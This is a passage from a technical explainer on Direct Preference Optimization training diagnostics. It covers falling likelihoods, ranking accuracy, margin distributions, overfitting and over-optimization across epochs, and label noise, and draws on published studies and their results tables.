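After one epoch, the chosen log-probabilities had fallen less under SquaredPO than under DPO, but its summaries were no better. The two models also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. With longer training, DPO deteriorated badly and SquaredPO did not, although SquaredPO's win rate against the model it started from stayed close to 50%. SquaredPO prevented damage more than it improved the model, and a loss that keeps the whole model close to its starting point would do the same.

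Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual responses. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% continued to lose probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

### Learning from chosen responses that are not worth imitating

All these methods assume that the chosen response deserves to stay probable. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested what happens when it does not. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two stronger or equal models on what was left. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks:

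| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Both models got worse when trained to imitate the chosen responses and slightly better when trained on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which Geng and colleagues call the delta. A supervised term on such data would train the model to imitate responses that make it worse.

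A simpler experiment shows how far training can push a model beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Preferring two headings to three lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The unequal pairs taught the model to write more or fewer headings without indicating how many it should write.

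The effect holds at a practical scale. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

Their evidence is mixed. Of the 21 pairings of Qwen models they tried, only two left the trained model worse than before. Both used the 72B model's answers as chosen responses and answers from the 32B or the 14B model as rejected responses. In both runs, the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that such a fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the model would write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. The small difference in quality between the two responses is another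 possible cause, since performance generally rose with that difference before levelling off.

Together these results suggest, but do not prove, that the quality of the chosen response compared with the model's own writing affects whether a fall matters. Geng and colleagues never kept the chosen log-probability from falling in the two harmful runs, and they do not report that it fell in the successful runs on weak data.

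### Separating the likelihood from the rest of the loss

None of these studies isolates the change in likelihood. Reward calibration comes closest, because the data and the value of the loss stay the same, but it changes the push on both responses at once. An experiment that separated them would need at least three controls:

- **A gentler version of DPO.** A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would show how much of the benefit comes from moving the model less. The comparison should use checkpoints with the same held-out margin and the same KL divergence from the reference model.
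- **A supervised term on different answers.** Applying the term to other good answers to the same prompts would give the model as much to imitate without directly holding up the recorded chosen responses.
- **Chosen responses of known quality.** Running the same remedy on answers better and worse than the model's own would test whether holding them up helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

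## What do individual margins show that the average hides?

The same mean margin can come from very different changes in individual pairs. In the table, two runs end with a mean margin of 0.5. In run A, every pair's margin changed by the same amount, while in run B half the margins rose a lot and the other half fell.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual margins | all at 0.5 | half at 1.5, half at −0.5 |
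| Mean margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Mean loss | 0.47 | 0.59 |

If the pairs at 1.5 in run B are the ones the reference model already ranked correctly, the whole rise in the mean came from pairs that needed no correction, while the misranked pairs got worse. We can't tell this from the margins, because a positive margin doesn't imply that the chosen response is now the more probable one, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

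Ordinary logs do contain a clue to the spread. The loss curve bends upwards, so pairs with negative margins add more to the mean loss than pairs with equally large positive margins take away. If m is the mean margin and s the standard deviation of the margins, then for a modest spread

$$\text{mean loss} \approx -\log\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,s^2$$

At step 50 in the Thinking Machines readout from the first section, for example, the two rewards differed by an average of 0.0215. If every pair had that margin, the loss would be 0.6825, but the reported loss was 0.684. The higher loss implies that the margins had a standard deviation of about 0.11, five times their mean. If they were normally distributed, about 58% would be positive, close to the 56.9% in the readout.

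### How the weight on a pair shrinks

The weight DPO puts on a pair, σ(−margin), is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. For positive margins it is at most e^(−margin), so it shrinks exponentially. In run B, the pairs at −0.5 have a weight of 0.62 and those at 1.5 have 0.18, so the half with negative margins now supplies 77% of the total weight. The share of negative margins therefore indicates which pairs will influence the next updates most, although the size of each pair's gradient also matters.

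The weight depends only on the margin, so it can shrink before the trained model ranks the pair correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, beta is 1, the reference model puts the chosen response 3 units behind the rejected one, and training has narrowed the deficit to 1. The margin is 2, so the weight has dropped to 0.12, but the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

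With a very large beta, the effect becomes a sharp cutoff. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss divided by beta then approaches zero for any pair whose raw gap exceeds the reference model's gap, even if both gaps are negative. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* similarly says that learning need not correct pairs that the earlier model ranked wrongly.

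Yang and colleagues go further and argue that pairs can become trapped on the wrong side, but at ordinary values of beta it is more accurate to say that they are slowed. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, however badly the reference model ranks it, and the weight never reaches zero. Updates on other pairs can also move a pair to the right side.

### The loss needed to correct a ranking

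Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how low the loss must fall before a wrongly ranked pair becomes correct. Let c be the rejected response's lead under the reference model, meaning its log-probability minus that of the chosen response. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The margin equals β times the sum of the current raw gap and c, so the raw gap is zero or more exactly when the margin is at least βc. Since the loss always falls as the margin rises, this happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc).

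In the worked pair from the first section, c is 20. At a beta of 0.1, βc is 2 and the loss must fall to 0.127. The pair's loss after training was 0.20, too high for a correct ranking. The requirement becomes severe as the reference model's error grows:

| Rejected response's lead under the reference model | Loss at which the two responses draw level | Weight on the pair at that point |
|---|---|---|
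| −10 (already correct) | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 47 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A pair that starts out ranked correctly by 10 units stays correct until its loss rises to 1.31, almost twice the starting value. A pair that starts out ranked incorrectly by 47 units becomes correct only when its loss falls to 0.009, and by then DPO has almost stopped increasing its margin. Two pairs can therefore have an average loss of 0.3 while one is ranked correctly and the other is not.

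The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any model and any dataset, but it does not rule out an optimiser reaching the required loss. How hard that loss is to reach also depends on beta. The log-probabilities must shift by c whatever the value of beta, but at a beta of 0.01 the two responses in the worked pair would become equally likely at a loss of 0.60 and a weight of 0.45, so DPO would still give the pair a large gradient.

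Chen and colleagues also show that IPO is more rigid. Its loss is lowest when the raw gap exceeds the reference model's by a fixed amount, 1/(2τ), where τ is its regularisation setting. With τ at 0.1 that amount is 5 units, so at the lowest possible loss the preferred response in the worked pair would still trail the rejected one by 15 units.

### Ranking accuracy in open models

Chen and colleagues derived the theorem to explain a surprising measurement. In 2024 they computed the ranking accuracy of well-known open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The table gives their results for four preference-tuned models on AlpacaFarm's validation set, where a random ranking would score 50%. An explanation of the idealized figures follows the table.

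| Model | Ranking accuracy, summed | Ranking accuracy, per token | Idealized, summed | Idealized, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% | 97% |

Preference tuning had barely changed the rankings. On the same data, with summed log-probabilities, the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both scored 42.1%, compared with 41.5% and 41.9% for the supervised models they started from. Scores probably fell below 50% because the chosen responses were longer. On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, which pairs Reddit replies, every model scored about 24% with sums and between 40% and 46% per token. Models could score high where the preferences were clearer or the style more uniform. On one synthetic dataset, most exceeded 90% per token.

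The idealized accuracy is what a model would reach if it optimised the objective perfectly and the data recorded the true share of raters, α, who prefer the chosen response. For each pair, the ideal raw gap is

$$\text{ideal gap} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If three of four raters prefer the chosen response in the worked pair, perfect training at a beta of 0.1 adds 11 units and leaves the chosen response 9 behind the rejected one. More than 88% of raters would have to prefer the chosen response for it to come out ahead. Even a perfectly trained model will therefore rank some pairs wrongly, because the raters' preference is too weak to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

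Actual accuracy differed from idealized accuracy by 19 to 59 percentage points, but the larger figures may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues did not know every model's beta, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum results. The table shows the medians. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote adds only about 0.7 units to the gap. To raise a summed accuracy near 42% to the reported minimum of 90%, about half the pairs would have to be within 0.7 units of a tie, which is implausible for whole responses. The low measured accuracies do not depend on this calculation.

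### Which pairs the growing margin came from

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic-HH with Pythia-2.8B and followed 1,000 training pairs. They split the pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly. The loss fell and the margin rose steadily in every group except the pairs that had gone from right to wrong. Yet at the lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs had become right. Most of the improvement in loss and margin came from widening the margins on pairs that were already right, and from improving wrong pairs by too little to change their order.

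Similar runs with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three seeds per model, showed the same pattern. All used one dataset, and the Llama runs lasted a single epoch. The theorem helps explain the result, since at the best checkpoint most correctly ranked pairs were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

The group averages need careful reading because pairs change groups during training. A pair can only go from wrong to right if its margin is positive, and only from right to wrong if its margin is negative. The margin in the right-to-wrong group therefore falls by definition. The size of each group is better evidence than its average margin, and a developer repeating the analysis should plot both.

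### Tests on newer models

Newer reference models still misrank a large share of pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues computed the reference gap on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a supervised model and one trained with SimPO. Stronger versions had fewer negative gaps, but even the SimPO model misranked about 45% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues calculate a similar figure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model. At a beta of 0.1, even the ideal RLHF model would prefer the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The standard deviation of the reference gaps was 46.7 units, so the last row of the theorem's table describes an ordinary pair.

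The calculation probably exaggerates how often the ideal model would be wrong. Its reward differences average 0.02, which in the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%. Such small differences hardly move the ideal model away from the reference model, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference model misranks. If the chosen responses are clearly better, the true reward differences are larger and the ideal model would correct more of those pairs.

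Yang and colleagues also followed individual pairs during training, although only with deliberately bad reference models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. At each step they measured the share of pairs with a positive margin but a wrong ranking, like the worked pair at −130 and −125. This share started at zero because every margin started at zero. It rose as margins grew, then fell as some pairs became correctly ranked, but under DPO many stopped just short of a correct ranking. When they added a target margin to the loss, most pairs reached one. The share is easy to compute from stored log-probabilities and shows how much of a high reward accuracy comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

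In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) tested trained DPO models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their quality. The better response has the better style in easy cases and the worse style in hard cases.

| Model trained with DPO | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 55.8% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 54.6% | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% |
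| Mistral-7B Instruct | 53.2% | 91.3% | 55.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 53.4% | 89.6% | 55.4% | 15.1% |

These models were far from random, even though their average of 54% is close to what guessing would produce. Their likelihoods followed style so closely that they ranked most of the hard cases the wrong way round.

Ranking accuracy is not always low. On UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, the same four kinds of DPO model scored between 65% and 82%. SimPO scored higher than DPO on three of the four, by up to 13 points. Part of that lead may come from how accuracy was measured, because Deng and colleagues treat SimPO's length-normalised ranking as equivalent to the ordinary one, although the two can disagree.

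### Does every wrong pair need correcting?

Several researchers have tried to focus training more on misranked pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues replace the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative, which keeps the pair's weight above one half until the chosen response is as likely as the rejected one. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on general instruction-following benchmarks. Deng and colleagues add a larger target margin for harder pairs and also report better win rates than DPO.

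*FocalPO* (2025) found the opposite. Emphasising pairs that the implicit reward got wrong gave worse results than DPO, and emphasising pairs it got right gave better ones. But the setting that did worse also changed DPO much more. It weighted pairs by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the judge's choice, while the other setting weighted them by p to the power 0.05. For a pair at even odds, these weights are 0.50 and 0.97. *FocalPO* also differs from the other two methods in that it sorts pairs by their margin, while they respond to the raw ordering.

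An uncorrected pair may not be a failure. Some labels are wrong, and some of the judges' preferences are so weak that the ideal model would leave the order alone. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate stopped rising together once the model had moved far from its starting point. A large share of misranked pairs is therefore a reason to inspect those pairs, but only weak evidence that the model should be trained harder on them.

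### Spread and tails

In *$\beta$-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) plotted the margin of every training pair in Anthropic-HH under Pythia-2.8B. The distribution had long tails in both directions. They took a very large positive margin as a sign that the model had little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one as a sign of a possible labelling error, and they built a filter on this interpretation. Length could also explain both tails, because their margins are sums over tokens.

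They also changed the data to see how the distribution of margins responds. In some pairs they kept the chosen response and replaced the rejected one with a sample from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which widened the quality gap. The margins spread further as the share of these pairs grew. Plain DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was 50.2% when a tenth of the pairs were modified and 29.2% when four tenths were. A widening spread can therefore come from the data mixture rather than a fault in the optimiser. The experiment does not show that the spread itself lowered the win rate, since the rejected responses had changed too.

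The method of training can widen the tails as well. Wu and colleagues tried giving each pair its own beta, which rose with its margin:

$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(M_i - M_0)\big]$$

Here M_i is the pair's margin, M_0 is a running average, β_0 is the usual beta and α is a scaling factor (not the share of raters). Setting a separate beta for each pair stretched the distribution in both directions. In the mixture with 40% high-contrast pairs, this lowered the win rate to 16.8%, while using the same rule to set one beta per batch raised it to 34.9%. Averaging over the batch dampens the effect of extreme pairs, which would otherwise receive extreme betas.

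A dashboard can show most of this with a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th. If the 95th rises while the 50th stays flat, a minority of pairs is producing the growth in the mean. If the 5th also falls, training is improving some pairs while making others worse. Both readings require the same pairs at every checkpoint, as the first section explains.

### Comparing margins across lengths and betas

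A threshold such as "margins above 2 are learned" does not transfer between pairs of different lengths. If the shift per token is steady, the margin grows in proportion to length, as in the first section's example, so making both responses four times longer multiplies it by four. If the shifts are mostly independent noise, the typical margin grows with the square root of length, so the same change only doubles it. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects fully for a steady shift but overcorrects for noise, which makes the margins of long pairs look unusually small.

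Averaging over tokens can also reverse a margin's sign. Suppose a chosen response of 50 tokens loses 10 units of log-likelihood and a rejected response of 250 tokens loses 25. With a beta of 0.1, the summed margin is +1.5. Per token, the chosen response lost 0.2 and the rejected one lost 0.1, so the averaged margin is negative. Both signs are correct, because DPO's loss depends on the sum, while the average describes how much a typical token changed.

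Dividing by beta puts margins from different runs on the same scale, but the same shift still affects a pair's weight differently when beta differs. A shift of 20 units reduces the weight to 0.12 at a beta of 0.1, and to 0.00005 at a beta of 0.5. The margin divided by beta is therefore right for judging how far a pair has moved, but judging whether DPO is still pushing the pair requires the margin with beta left in.

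Beta also changes the shape of the distribution of reward differences. When Deng and colleagues trained their own method with betas from 1 to 5, higher values made the distribution more sharply peaked and the chosen responses less probable. Rescaling the reward differences after training would not turn one distribution into another.

Percentiles and z-scores don't depend on the margin's units. A z-score subtracts the mean of a set of margins and divides by their standard deviation, so it shows which pairs are unusual for that run. In *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), 99.9% of pairs had a reward gap below 0.45 for Mistral and below 0.90 for Llama 3, so the same gap would mark very different pairs in the two runs. But z-scores don't show whether a margin is above or below zero, so a pair with a z-score of −1 may have a positive or negative margin. They also stay the same if every margin in a run doubles.

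| Form of the margin | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| As logged, with beta | the weight DPO still puts on a pair | differences in length, and distance moved when betas differ |
| Divided by beta | how far a pair has moved since the reference model | differences in length |
| Per token, each response by its own length | comparing short and long pairs | the quantity DPO optimises; its sign can differ |
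| Z-score or percentile | finding unusual pairs within one run | whether the whole set has moved, and which side of zero a pair is on |

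## Can the curves reveal overfitting?

A training margin may keep rising because the model is still learning a general preference or because it is memorising particular pairs. Practitioners call memorisation "overfitting", but they also use the word for two other problems, and a developer needs different evidence for each.

| Meaning of overfitting | What happens | Where it could show |
|---|---|---|
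| Memorisation | the model learns details of the training pairs that do not carry over to new ones | training and held-out margins, compared at the same checkpoint |
| Held-out deterioration | loss, margin or accuracy gets worse on held-out pairs | the held-out curves |
| Over-optimization | the model's own answers get worse while the training objective, or another stand-in for quality, improves | behavioural evaluation at several checkpoints |

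These problems can occur separately. A model can memorise its training pairs while its held-out margins still improve, and its answers can get worse before it has trained on any pair twice.

### The best margin for a pair with one label

Suppose a share η of raters prefer the chosen response, and let m be the pair's margin. Averaged over the raters, the DPO loss is

$$-\eta\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\eta)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

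Its slope is σ(m) − η, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) equals η. The best margin is therefore the logarithm of the preference odds, as in the earlier formula for the ideal raw gap:

$$m^{*} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this is the optimum whenever the model is free to fit every pair separately. If three of four raters prefer the chosen response, the best margin is 1.10, and anything larger raises the loss. With a single label, η is 1 and a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best.

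Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite margin requires the rejected response to have zero probability, whatever the value of beta. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore weakens as the recorded preferences approach unanimity, and small samples are often unanimous even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer a response, its best margin is 1.39, but three raters will all make the same choice about half the time, and a single rater always produces a unanimous record.

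Their alternative, IPO, avoids this with its fixed target of 1/(2τ). With Δ for the margin before multiplication by beta, its loss for a pair is proportional to

$$\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. The table gives the best Δ for a single pair under each loss, with beta and τ both set to 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
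|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100%, or a single label | no finite value | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses and one label for each pair. After 18,000 steps, DPO always chose the top-ranked response at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when regularisation was strong. A developer should therefore expect the margin to level off under IPO. A DPO margin that keeps rising slowly is normal and is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

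A target margin does not always limit over-optimization. In SimPO, it shifts the logistic loss so that pairs keep a high weight for longer, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that larger targets made over-optimization worse.

The lack of a finite optimum matters less in a short run, because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows. If the margin's gradient kept the same length, raising a pair's margin from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as many updates as raising it from 0 to 5. Pairs also share parameters, so if the model cannot tell two similar pairs apart, conflicting labels keep both margins finite, just as disagreement between raters would on a single pair. Once the model has learned to distinguish the pairs, it can fit each label separately, and both training margins can grow without limit.

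*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applies the argument to facts the model does not know, where the reference model gives both candidate answers almost no probability. If training adds no knowledge, DPO can still widen the margin indefinitely, so the model becomes more confident without being right more often. The paper proposes limiting the margin at the first token, where the candidate answers usually diverge.

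### Decline within a single epoch

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) provides the main early evidence of over-optimization in DPO. Its models are small and old by current standards, but it evaluates text the models generated at several points in training, which few studies of the curves do.

They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, then trained them for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1. They tried seven values of beta for each method. Smaller values allow more KL divergence from the reference model (a larger KL budget). GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

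As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. The 6.9B runs with large budgets peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then declined as the divergence kept growing. The peak came after only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9B model trained with IPO declined little or not at all, so a finite target may help, though it did not prevent the decline in the smaller models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw similar trends with DPO and SLiC on Gemma2-2B and Anthropic-HH.

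Repetition cannot explain the decline, because no model trained on the same pair twice. The usual check for overfitting, comparing the training and held-out curves, is weak in the first epoch. The software scores each batch before the model trains on it, so the training margins are effectively held-out margins, except where prompts or responses recur. The two curves should therefore nearly coincide whether the model's answers are getting better or worse.

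#### How well loss and accuracy tracked the win rate

For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared within each model size. The loss was no more informative about the win rate than reward accuracy.

The result for the loss is less conclusive than that for accuracy. Beta scales the margins, so losses from runs with different betas are not directly comparable. With 256 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could hide a weak relationship. The experiment gives good reason not to choose between runs with different betas by their reward accuracy, but it provides less evidence about whether the loss could identify the best checkpoint within one run.

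Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also plotted win rates against the average fall in the implicit reward of held-out chosen responses. Win rates rose as the reward began to fall, then declined as it fell further. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The plot supports the first claim better than the second. ACPO, for example, raised the chosen reward and still beat DPO on its hallucination test.

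For the relationship with KL divergence, they fitted a curve from earlier work on RLHF. With d for the square root of the divergence, it is

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), but a developer needs win rates to estimate a and b, so they cannot find the peak from the KL divergence alone. A quadratic in d fitted the data about as well, so the fit is not evidence for this formula in particular.

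#### Answers outside the dataset

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the recorded pairs constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them equal probability. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a model that writes each half the time can reach the same loss as a model that almost always writes C. When the researchers trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, much of the probability moved to paths outside the data. The paths that gained it varied between runs.

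Held-out pairs have the same limitation, because they also contain only recorded responses. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the risk during training instead. They train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them to favour responses on which the models agree. In a simplified setting, their guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy, rather than everything a model might write.

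### What happens over repeated epochs

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared one and two epochs of DPO training on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.2-3B. The second epoch did not consistently improve win rates, accuracy on test pairs or scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for ranking responses.

Supervised fine-tuning provides more evidence. Its validation loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in held-out demonstrations. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but further epochs improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score.

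*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger version of this pattern with long reasoning demonstrations. Every model received 51,200 single-example updates, so models trained for more epochs saw fewer distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training responses that matched the model's top prediction.

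| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B token accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo3-7B improved until it had almost completely memorised its training data, even though its validation loss rose substantially with more epochs. Part of the gain came from learning to finish its attempts, since an unfinished attempt has no final answer to mark. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their attempts, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. A loss averaged over thousands of tokens is a poor measure of this ability.

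Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 8 epochs and then fell by more than half. Its token accuracy was already near its maximum, so the token accuracy curve could not show the decline. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs. This works for Olmo3-7B, but the signal would have come slightly late for Qwen3-4B.

#### Why a worse loss can accompany better answers

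*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers one explanation, based on pretraining with repeated data. Validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the validation text, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on whether the correct option is more probable than the others. If the correct option's log-probability falls from −2 to −3 and a wrong option's falls from −3 to −6, the loss on the correct option rises, but its lead over the wrong option grows from 1 to 3. In the study, the gap between correct and wrong options kept widening after validation loss had begun to rise.

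#### Where validation loss works

The InstructGPT finding does not always hold. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from business customers. After about two epochs, validation loss rose, judged quality did not improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, lower loss tended to go with higher quality (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88), but this relationship did not hold across model families.

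Validation loss suits the data in that study unusually well. An evaluator graded every demonstration, and a model revised it until it passed, so the final judge's scores came close to measuring how much a response resembled the demonstrations. The match is less close for a broad set of instructions with many acceptable answers.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) also supports using validation loss, here for programming. On every benchmark it tested, the loss reached its minimum before the third epoch. On MBPP+, a set of Python problems, the estimated chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts was 88.4% after both one and two epochs and 87.2% after three. The drop between the second and third epochs was statistically significant but small.

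The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Validation loss was a useful guide where good answers closely resembled the demonstrations, but not where the model still had to learn something that the average loss hardly reflected, such as how to finish a long argument. None of these experiments used preference pairs, so they cannot show how many epochs of DPO are too many.

### When the held-out loss and accuracy disagree

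A rising held-out DPO loss can also mislead, for a reason specific to preference pairs. Suppose a model has a positive margin on 70 of 100 held-out pairs and a negative margin on the other 30. Training then triples every margin without changing any sign:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on the 70 pairs | +1 | +3 |
| Margins on the 30 pairs | −1 | −3 |
| Mean margin | 0.4 | 1.2 |
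| Reward accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean loss | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The mean margin suggests improvement, the accuracy suggests no change and the loss suggests serious overfitting. The loss rises because the model has become overconfident. By the preference-odds formula, the best size for these margins is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for a model that is right 70% of the time. Dividing the later margins by 3.5 when computing the loss would remove almost all of the increase without changing the model's outputs. If accuracy also falls, rescaling cannot fix the problem, because the model is ranking more pairs in the wrong order.

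A low loss does limit how far reward accuracy can fall below its best possible value. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. This bound is loose, since a loss within 0.02 of the minimum still allows accuracy to be 20 percentage points below its best.

DPO may be unable to reach the minimum loss for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so DPO's lowest possible loss is 0.69, which it reaches by scoring all three responses equally, and a larger model or more data would not lower it. A predictor that estimated the preference for each pair separately could reach 0.50.

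### Generalization when some labels are wrong

Held-out accuracy can stay high even when many training labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves this for a simplified case. The prompts form two clusters in the model's embedding space, the responses are single tokens, and the preferred token depends on the cluster. Each training label is flipped with probability ε. Training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has moved far from its starting value.

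Their measure of error is the share of new pairs whose margin is zero or negative. With N training pairs, d embedding dimensions and γ for how tightly each cluster is concentrated, they show that if the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the error is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

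for some constant c. The flipped labels largely cancel out, because they push in no consistent direction while the correct labels all support the same rule. How much data this takes depends strongly on the noise. The required number of pairs grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 10% to 40% wrong labels multiplies it by about 16.

The concentration of the clusters matters just as much. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ when γ is 1, but 0.47 when γ is 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing.

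Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements from Anthropic's persona datasets, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, and averaged the results over ten runs. Test accuracy held up longer for a behaviour whose positive and negative statements were far apart in the model's embeddings than for one whose statements were close together. The trends were similar for all three losses, so IPO's finite target did not change the overall pattern in these short runs.

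These results concern the early part of training. A model trained for longer can learn the flipped labels individually. If 20% of the labels in both sets are wrong and the model has learned only the true rule, its reward accuracy should be about 80% on both. Training accuracy well above 80% would then indicate that the model has memorised wrong labels, though identifying those labels is harder.

### Interpreting a gap between training and held-out margins

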